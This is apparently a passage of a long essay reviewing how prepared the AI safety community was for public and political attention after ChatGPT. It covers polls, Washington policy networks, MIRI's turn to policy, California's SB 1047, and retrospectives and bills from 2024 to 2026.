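There was a lot of press coverage, and *TIME* alone had published both Yudkowsky and Hendrycks. But nobody in the thread counted how much of the coverage was sympathetic, and by at least one measure it had little effect on readers. Trippenbach and colleagues found that very few people searched the internet for "AI extinction", even after the CAIS statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

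The polls partly support the reply. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 American adults in April 2023 on subjects including a pause in AI research and an AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a later Rethink Priorities survey, in which 59 per cent of respondents agreed with the statement and 26 per cent disagreed. The most common objection, given by 36 per cent of those who disagreed, was that other problems mattered more, especially climate change.

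Agreeing with a statement in a survey takes little effort. Wilson, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a finding that 72 per cent of American adults worry little or not at all about the risks of AI. Both figures can be true, because a person may think preventing extinction should be a global priority and still rarely think about it. That leaves room for persuasion. In Wilson's small pilot study, 52 per cent of people became at least moderately more concerned after reading one three-minute article. But the public in 2023 was mostly willing to agree without being very concerned, and legislators had little to fear from ignoring public opinion.

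The British government had promised an initial £100 million to its Foundation Model Taskforce, which Ras1513 agreed was "far and away the biggest win to date". But when ministers announced the taskforce in April, they also wanted it to help Britain build and adopt its own AI models, so not all of the money was for safety.

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022 amid allegations of fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and the company owned a large stake in Anthropic. Ras1513 doubted that the public connected any of this with AI risk. The reply's author agreed about the public but thought that journalists and officials knew about the connection, that opponents brought it up as often as they could, and that it had seriously damaged the standing of the community's most powerful members with insiders, though enough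 was left to work with. Neither mentioned that the bankruptcy also removed a major source of money less than three weeks before ChatGPT came out, when a spokesperson or a writer would have been most useful.

The reply's author granted that people who share Yudkowsky's views could reasonably call 2023 a failure, because they think only strict international treaties would be enough, and no treaty was close. Most of the community disagreed with that view, and for them getting the subject into the Overton window was a victory of sorts. Another commenter was even more positive, calling the results astounding for "a bunch of contrarian weirdos with below-average social skills". This commenter thought it lucky that LessWrong had not produced more material for the general public, because most people accept a simple argument that very capable AI could be dangerous, and writers from the forum would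 have been tempted to add theories of decision-making and consciousness that are much harder to defend.

Ras1513 had asked about preparation, but these replies mostly describe results. Good results in spring 2023 are weak evidence that anybody had planned for them, because the community could have been lucky.

### People in Washington

Better evidence came from a commenter who had been in Washington for about a year and a half. The commenter knew fairly well ten to twenty people who worked full time on AI policy or whose main goal was to improve it, and had met perhaps a hundred more once or twice. Most had been doing this since before 2022. These people had ordinary jobs in government and think tanks, and held meetups. Few spent much time on LessWrong, although many read its writers on Twitter. The commenter knew of no secret mission or powerful group coordinating them.

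Ras1513 asked whether any policy was making progress, and pointed to the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, and export controls as measures that had made AI chips scarcer in China. They counted these as successes, reasoning that the United States can supervise AI only if it controls the hardware. That reasoning is sound, but the government adopted both measures in 2022 largely for economic and military reasons, and would very likely have done something similar if nobody had worried about extinction.

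Someone else concluded that these staff were generally unconcerned about existential risk. The Washington commenter disagreed mildly, saying that people there did take it seriously but tended to put the chance of extinction at 0.5 to 10 per cent, whereas 30 per cent or more was common on LessWrong. People with such different estimates could agree on every fact about AI chips and still want different laws. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent will care a good deal about what a policy does if humanity survives, while someone at 80 per cent will trade almost anything for a small reduction in the risk.

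Another reply to Ras1513 listed careers that had begun years earlier. Jason Matheny co-chaired the task force that wrote the US government's strategic plan for AI research in 2016, then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. By 2023 he headed the RAND Corporation, which advises the American military. Another commenter noted that he had once worked at FHI. Rob Miles had been explaining AI safety on YouTube since 2017. Kelsey Piper started writing for the news site Vox in 2018, the same year that Rohin Shah started his newsletter. The commenter who listed them asked whether any of them could have done better, or whether computer scientists who weren't good at talking to people should have drawn up a media plan instead.

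Matheny's career is close to the "sleeper cell" that Ras1513 had imagined, except that nobody directed it. Ras1513 had understood Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz to say that nobody special was working out of public view. After hearing about Matheny, and hearing from Hendrycks, from the FHI researcher and from the organizer of AI Safety Info, Ras1513 decided that LessWrong "was not actually the epicenter" and found this very encouraging. The AI Safety Info organizer, who had drawn a map of the field to help people understand it, replied that many had a poor picture of it.

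But this network was not much use to newcomers if someone could read the forum for ten years without learning that it existed. The frightened reader near Washington who wanted something to propose to a member of Congress lived near a hundred people who might have helped, but asked on a psychiatrist's blog instead. Another commenter, an outsider who knew that people had chosen Washington as the place to be from about 2015, guessed that they had "not much" of a plan for a sudden shift in the Overton window.

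### Requests that nobody had ready

The commenter at an industry lab who wished for "huge asks" had prepared differently, by advising people who make important decisions, individually or in small groups. They thought this had gone fairly well, though it left little public evidence. This approach suits a slow shift in opinion, but when the audience arrives all at once, only small requests are ready.

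One commenter argued that convincing people of a danger is useless unless they then do something helpful, and that nobody could communicate a good plan for dealing with AI risk because nobody had one. Ras1513 answered that some actions could still be useful without a complete solution, such as regulation that only buys time. The commenter replied that OpenAI had also been somebody's plan, and it had sped up AI. The commenter added that humanity dying a year or two later is still not a very desirable outcome, and that it is hard to rally people behind it.

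But OpenAI's founders set out to build advanced AI, and a law that limits training runs doesn't have the same obvious way of going wrong. The point about delay is better, because extra time is worth much more if researchers can use it to make AI safe. People who were hopeful about alignment research therefore had good reason to ask for a delay, while people who despaired of it had to ask for something closer to a permanent ban.

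Another commenter asked whether Ras1513 wanted to stop dangerous superhuman AI so that people could build a safe kind later, or to ban superhuman AI forever. A permanent ban was a lot simpler, and the commenter thought an openly anti-AI movement might attract millions of supporters, though a small elite that wanted the technology could still ignore them. A community that included both camps would have had trouble agreeing on a slogan or a bill.

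By July 2023 there were nevertheless proposals to choose from. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues at universities, think tanks and AI companies, came out early that month. It proposed that governments set safety standards for the most capable models, require developers to register and report what they were building, and obtain powers to enforce the rules, possibly through licences. Developers would have to assess a model's risks before release and let outsiders examine it. Somebody could have taken these proposals to a legislator. A link to the paper appeared on LessWrong five days before Ras1513 asked why there were no plans, and the question eventually received nearly six times as many points as the link.

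In April Zach Stein-Perlman posted *AI policy ideas: Reading list*, a collection of links to other people's suggestions. The same month Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, published twelve ideas for American policy, including licences for frontier models, tracking advanced chips and mandatory accident reporting. So people did have policies to ask for, although nobody had a plan that would solve the whole problem. But these documents came out four to eight months after ChatGPT, and Muehlhauser still called his ideas tentative.

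## How later events and self-assessments test the answers, from late 2023 to 2026

### Second thoughts about politics

By late 2023, some people who had expected little from politics were publicly changing their minds. In a LessWrong discussion about honesty in AI governance, a commenter who worked at OpenAI wrote that "doomers", the forum's word for people who think catastrophe is likely, had been "far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT". The commenter had predicted this beforehand in conversations with Yudkowsky and others, and thought the doomers had trusted their own models of how AI would develop too much, especially models with a very fast takeoff.

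Another commenter had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021. They had changed their mind mainly because they now thought the basic idea of Yudkowsky's fire-alarm essay was false, since something had alarmed many people and changed the situation. They had also resolved to trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works less when he didn't back it with a clear model. This is one person's testimony, but it suggests that MIRI's pessimism spread to people who might otherwise have looked harder at policy.

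The same person had another objection to policy work that they still mostly stood by in 2023. They hadn't known of any policy that seemed likely to help, and they disliked seeing effective altruists seek powerful positions without making clear that they had no ideas to carry out once there. The two reasons reinforce each other, since people who expect no political opening have little reason to draft a bill, and without a bill, politics looks even less promising.

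The OpenAI commenter also gave some support to the excuse of hindsight. People seem to take AI risk about as seriously as they take AGI itself. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another of the field's most cited researchers, started to worry once AGI seemed realistic to them. If regulators are similar, they wouldn't have listened before ChatGPT whatever the community did. This weakens the case for an early public campaign, but not the case for private preparation.

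The same commenter thought that people in Washington had been too slow and cautious after ChatGPT, and that at least one person with solid credentials there should have said publicly that they feared an AI takeover. The commenter added in their defence that such people often can't talk about their successes, such as their part in executive orders, so outsiders undervalue them. So the Washington network that had so encouraged Ras1513 in July did exist, but nobody represented it publicly.

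### MIRI puts policy first

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would now put policy first, communications second and research third. Its policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until researchers understood it far better. If governments wouldn't agree to that, MIRI wanted them to at least build an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to.

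MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and outsiders had reacted better than it expected. Yudkowsky's essay was the most-visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. MIRI attended a Senate forum on AI where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", slang for a personal estimate of the chance of catastrophe. MIRI wrote that it would not have predicted this level of interest at the start of 2023.

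The dates in the announcement count against a staff shortage as the explanation, at least for MIRI. It had begun its last big research push in 2017, and in December 2020 its leadership wrote that the push had largely failed. For the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan, talked to others in the field and wrote up its views, while some smaller research continued. So it had people available and no favourite project, but it didn't turn to politics until after ChatGPT. By its own account, an international halt had seemed so obviously hard to get that a technical solution looked more hopeful, even with little progress.

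Lisa Thiergart of MIRI dissented in a footnote. She agreed with a short push on policy but saw MIRI's longer-term advantage in research. She thought officials and company leaders lacked technical evidence and usable safety standards more than philosophical arguments, and she didn't expect much regulation within one to three years. MIRI called its policy efforts very unlikely to save anyone, and chose them because every other plan looked worse.

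In September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT came out, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the kind of readable book that some of Ras1513's commenters had wanted. It became a bestseller. *The Problem*, a free explainer that makes much the same case, says that the pace of AI caught governments and voters "flat-footed", and outlines policy steps that might avert a catastrophe.

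### What seventeen insiders regretted

McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for the nonprofit FAR.AI's *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked each about the field's big mistakes. Ben Cottier's answer was the closest to Ras1513's. He thought the field should have been readier for the "reckoning moment" when AI risk became mainstream, with more coherent arguments and reasonable answers to objections.

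Most of the others had different regrets. Nine complained of too much abstract theory, eight of insularity, and six of poor communication. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad. Only three said the movement had underrated the public and government. McLean counted only the people who brought a theme up, so more than three may have held this view. He also didn't choose the 17 interviewees to be representative. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many of the interviewees criticized it.

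Those who did regret the neglect of politics blamed attitudes more than workload. Jamie Bernardi attributed the neglect to mistrust of governments among LessWrong's readers, too little faith that people can solve coordination problems, and a dislike of consensus views. Holly Elmore thought many people had wanted the answer to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Her explanation is hard to prove, but it would help explain why so few people in the field had gone into anything else.

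The interviews also show how little the field agreed on a message even after a year of public attention. Four people thought some advocates came across as too extreme or weird. David Krueger thought the opposite, that people were too scared to say "AI might take over". He thought such language gets attention and makes the concern clear. Two others regretted that safety researchers had dismissed AI ethics researchers. Staff at FHI had foreseen that quarrel in 2019 but had no time to prevent it.

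### A drafted bill with backers

California's SB 1047 failed for reasons other than a lack of proposals. The bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and answer to the state's attorney general if it caused a disaster. The lobbying arm of CAIS, Hendrycks's organization, co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

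The public broadly supported measures such as SB 1047, according to *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of LessWrong posts on the state of AI safety. So by the summer of 2024 the advocates had a bill, an organization, famous supporters and public opinion, which is most of what Ras1513 had wanted them to have ready. But they had less influence than some of the state's largest companies over the governor, whose signature they needed.

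The lack of proposals in 2023 still mattered. The bill passed both houses less than two years after ChatGPT's release, which would have been impossible without a draft. A year after the veto, Newsom signed a weaker successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But a company with a weak framework mostly just has to follow it. An earlier start might have given the advocates more allies around the governor, but that would be an argument for Ras1513's network of trusted people rather than for preparing a plan in advance.

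### Preparing for 40 per cent

*Our current big stupid*, a short LessWrong post from about 2024, argues that the community was still making the same mistake. Its author writes that for ten years, people who wanted to stop others from building dangerous AI had responded by researching how to build AI, and had considered it gauche to ask governments for a ban. They were unprepared when the public turned out to be fairly receptive. The author expected another such moment before AI could do everything people can. Perhaps 40 per cent of the public would then realize that AI really could take over, for example if another 1 per cent of people lost their jobs every month. The author thought almost nobody on LessWrong was working out what governments could do with that much support.

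The author's own suggestion was to treat AI chip manufacturing like uranium enrichment. Chips are much harder to make, so researchers should be studying supply chains, choke points and factories in countries that the United States can't easily sanction. This work would have been useful whether or not the 40 per cent ever arrived.

One reply recalled that as late as early 2023 Yudkowsky thought anyone attempting AI policy was hopelessly naive, and should first try to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them, to learn how hard policy is. Another tried to reconstruct his reasoning with rough numbers. Suppose he once thought the chance of doom was 50 per cent if people worked on alignment and 99 per cent if they worked only on an AI ban. Alignment work would then have a 50 per cent chance of saving the world, and a ban 1 per cent. If he later changed the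 chances of doom to 99 and 95 per cent, alignment work would have a 1 per cent chance of saving the world and a ban 5 per cent, so he should switch to working on a ban, even though he had become much gloomier overall. A researcher who had instead become more hopeful about alignment should continue researching it.

A third commenter objected that Yudkowsky probably already put alignment's chance of failure at about 98 per cent by early 2023, and that MIRI's leaders had been pessimistic since at least 2016. If that is right, alignment would save two worlds in 100 and a ban would save one. A difference that small can justify choosing research, but it doesn't justify treating people who chose policy as naive.

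Others doubted that 40 per cent would be enough. One cited a study of which American policies pass, where the coefficient was 0.03 for the preferences of average citizens, 0.76 for those of economic elites and 0.56 for those of interest groups. These figures suggest that public opinion has almost no effect. But the mathematician Spencer Greenberg had pointed out that the study's model explained only 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and concluded, "We have no idea why policies are getting passed." SB 1047 fits the view that public opinion has little effect, but one bill is weak evidence.

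At least one person in the thread was already working on part of the problem, studying how governments could detect and respond to AI emergencies ("emergency preparedness"). This commenter said that serious talk about policy rarely reached LessWrong because some of the people involved worked for governments and couldn't share their thinking, and some didn't expect the forum's readers to have much to add. But the commenter agreed that there were few serious conversations about futures with much greater public concern, because most governance specialists kept to what was already politically possible. This gap resembles the one in 2020.

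In a related exchange in about 2025, someone asked why LessWrong didn't focus more on governance and outreach. A user who organizes events for the wider rationalist community replied that when a community doesn't do something, usually no individual in it has taken the job on, and that when somebody does, it looks like that person's work rather than the community's. The user suggested asking about particular people instead. The organization behind the site had just helped publish *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a very fast AI takeoff, and Yudkowsky, Alexander and Mowshowitz all did a lot of outreach. The questioner accepted much of this, having heard from a friend that many of the most competent people had already moved into governance and now had little reason to post.

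This is a good correction to Ras1513, who wrote as though somebody had been in charge. Hendrycks, Matheny and Ord each decided to act and did so. But people are also influenced by what those around them approve of. When forum users respond to a small contest for persuasive arguments by arguing over whether anyone should hold one, others become less likely to volunteer, even though no one has made a decision for the community.

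### Two retrospectives from 2026

The first part of *Have we already lost?*, posted in April 2026, describes the plan its author believed the field was following in mid-2024. AI companies would promise to pause if tests showed that their models had become dangerous. Researchers would use the time gained to build AI systems good enough to help with alignment, then use that help to develop technical and policy solutions. The author thinks the last step got the least effort, and that many people hoped to "wing it". The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future.

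Eighteen months after ChatGPT, this part of the field did have a plan, but it depended on companies keeping voluntary promises and gave the public almost nothing to do. One person replied that the plan really belonged to the circle around Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley, and that others had been trying to get different plans under way too.

The second part of *Have we already lost?* concedes that such promises seem unlikely to hold, although its author had helped write the original proposal for them. Other companies adopted looser versions, and even Anthropic, the first to adopt one, later weakened its own. The new American administration explicitly opposed AI safety and revoked several measures that the author had counted as progress. No plan from 2015 would have prevented this, although a movement with support in both parties might have lost less.

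The author also estimates that Anthropic now employs more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill. Commenters disputed this, and one thought it plausible for technical work but false for policy and public opinion. If it is even roughly true, many of the most capable people now work for a company that any serious law would regulate. That is a different kind of shortage from the earlier one, when FHI's junior researcher had a fifth of their time for each topic.

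That worry recurs throughout *What just happened?*, an August 2026 retrospective by Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo thinks events have supported those who expected a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did, which further weakens foom as a justification for neglecting politics. He also says alignment researchers helped to make ChatGPT. In 2021 OpenAI was developing WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Its lead, John Schulman, presented it partly as alignment work, since a model that can look things up might be more honest, and several researchers joined for that reason. One member of the team called ChatGPT "WebGPT minus the Web", and as far as Ngo knows, it inherited much of WebGPT's code.

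ChatGPT was also trained on people's ratings, using a method that Paul Christiano and other alignment researchers had developed. Christiano thinks the product would have had a similar effect without it. Ngo answers that in OpenAI's own tests, people preferred a small model trained this way to one more than a hundred times larger that had learned only from examples. Either way, some of the people Ras1513 considered unprepared had been working on the prototype, so they were better placed than anyone to guess that the public might soon be talking to such a system.

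Ngo attributes the field's silence to fear of criticizing powerful people, especially at AI companies. When he reread an old post that had raised the problem, he found that he had strongly downvoted it, and he thinks he did so because he was scared of alienating OpenAI. The distrust that Ras1513 heard about mostly concerned the public. Ngo's account adds deference to the companies, which would have made it awkward to prepare a campaign for regulating them. But he doesn't conclude that the field should have lobbied more. He thinks governance work backfires even more easily than technical research, and he lists trying to make the American government take AGI much more seriously among the strategies likely to repeat old mistakes.

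### The position in late 2026

People who asked politicians directly have had more success than the sceptics predicted. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that his organization, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, mostly after cold emails, and that 112 backed its campaign on binding regulation, extinction risk and superintelligence. Some people had advised him to stick to "current issues". Lawmakers who answer such an email are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues, and supporting a campaign is much easier than voting for a law. Still, ControlAI needed no technical breakthrough, so somebody could have tried this years earlier, though perhaps with fewer replies before ChatGPT.

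American voters are also sceptical of AI, but *Have we already lost?* attributes this to everyday concerns such as electricity use and lost jobs, not extinction. That matches the message tests of 2025 and 2026. An advocate can probably win support for slowing AI down without convincing people that it might kill them, but those supporters may be content with a law that only protects jobs.

Large requests are no longer scarce. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence outright. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. Companies that broke the law would face the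 "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison, and the United States would seek agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere. Something similar seemed absurd in early 2023, when the frightened reader near Washington wished for it.

*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) notes that the bill came amid calls for a pause from both industry and government. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, so the fear that Ngo describes has at least eased. But the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, and President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. It had not become law by early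 December.

Technical work has advanced too, though perhaps too slowly. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, another post from 2026, compares the person-years that alignment might need with those spent on earlier engineering feats. It rates the problem as harder than the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme, guesses that researchers are 10 to 20 per cent of the way there, and doubts that they are on track to finish in time.

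Forecasters keep misjudging how much time alignment researchers have. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and those who were too optimistic were mostly company leaders. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent by September. In a late 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of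 other important open problems.

These misses make it more excusable to have failed to foresee ChatGPT in 2015, since people with far better data did badly over a year and a half. They are less of an excuse for waiting, because nearly all of them were in the same direction. Todd also found that forecasters had been right to expect no large effect on employment so far, so the job losses described in *Our current big stupid* have not yet happened on a scale that frightens 40 per cent of the public. Anyone planning for that should probably assume it will come sooner than the forecasts suggest.
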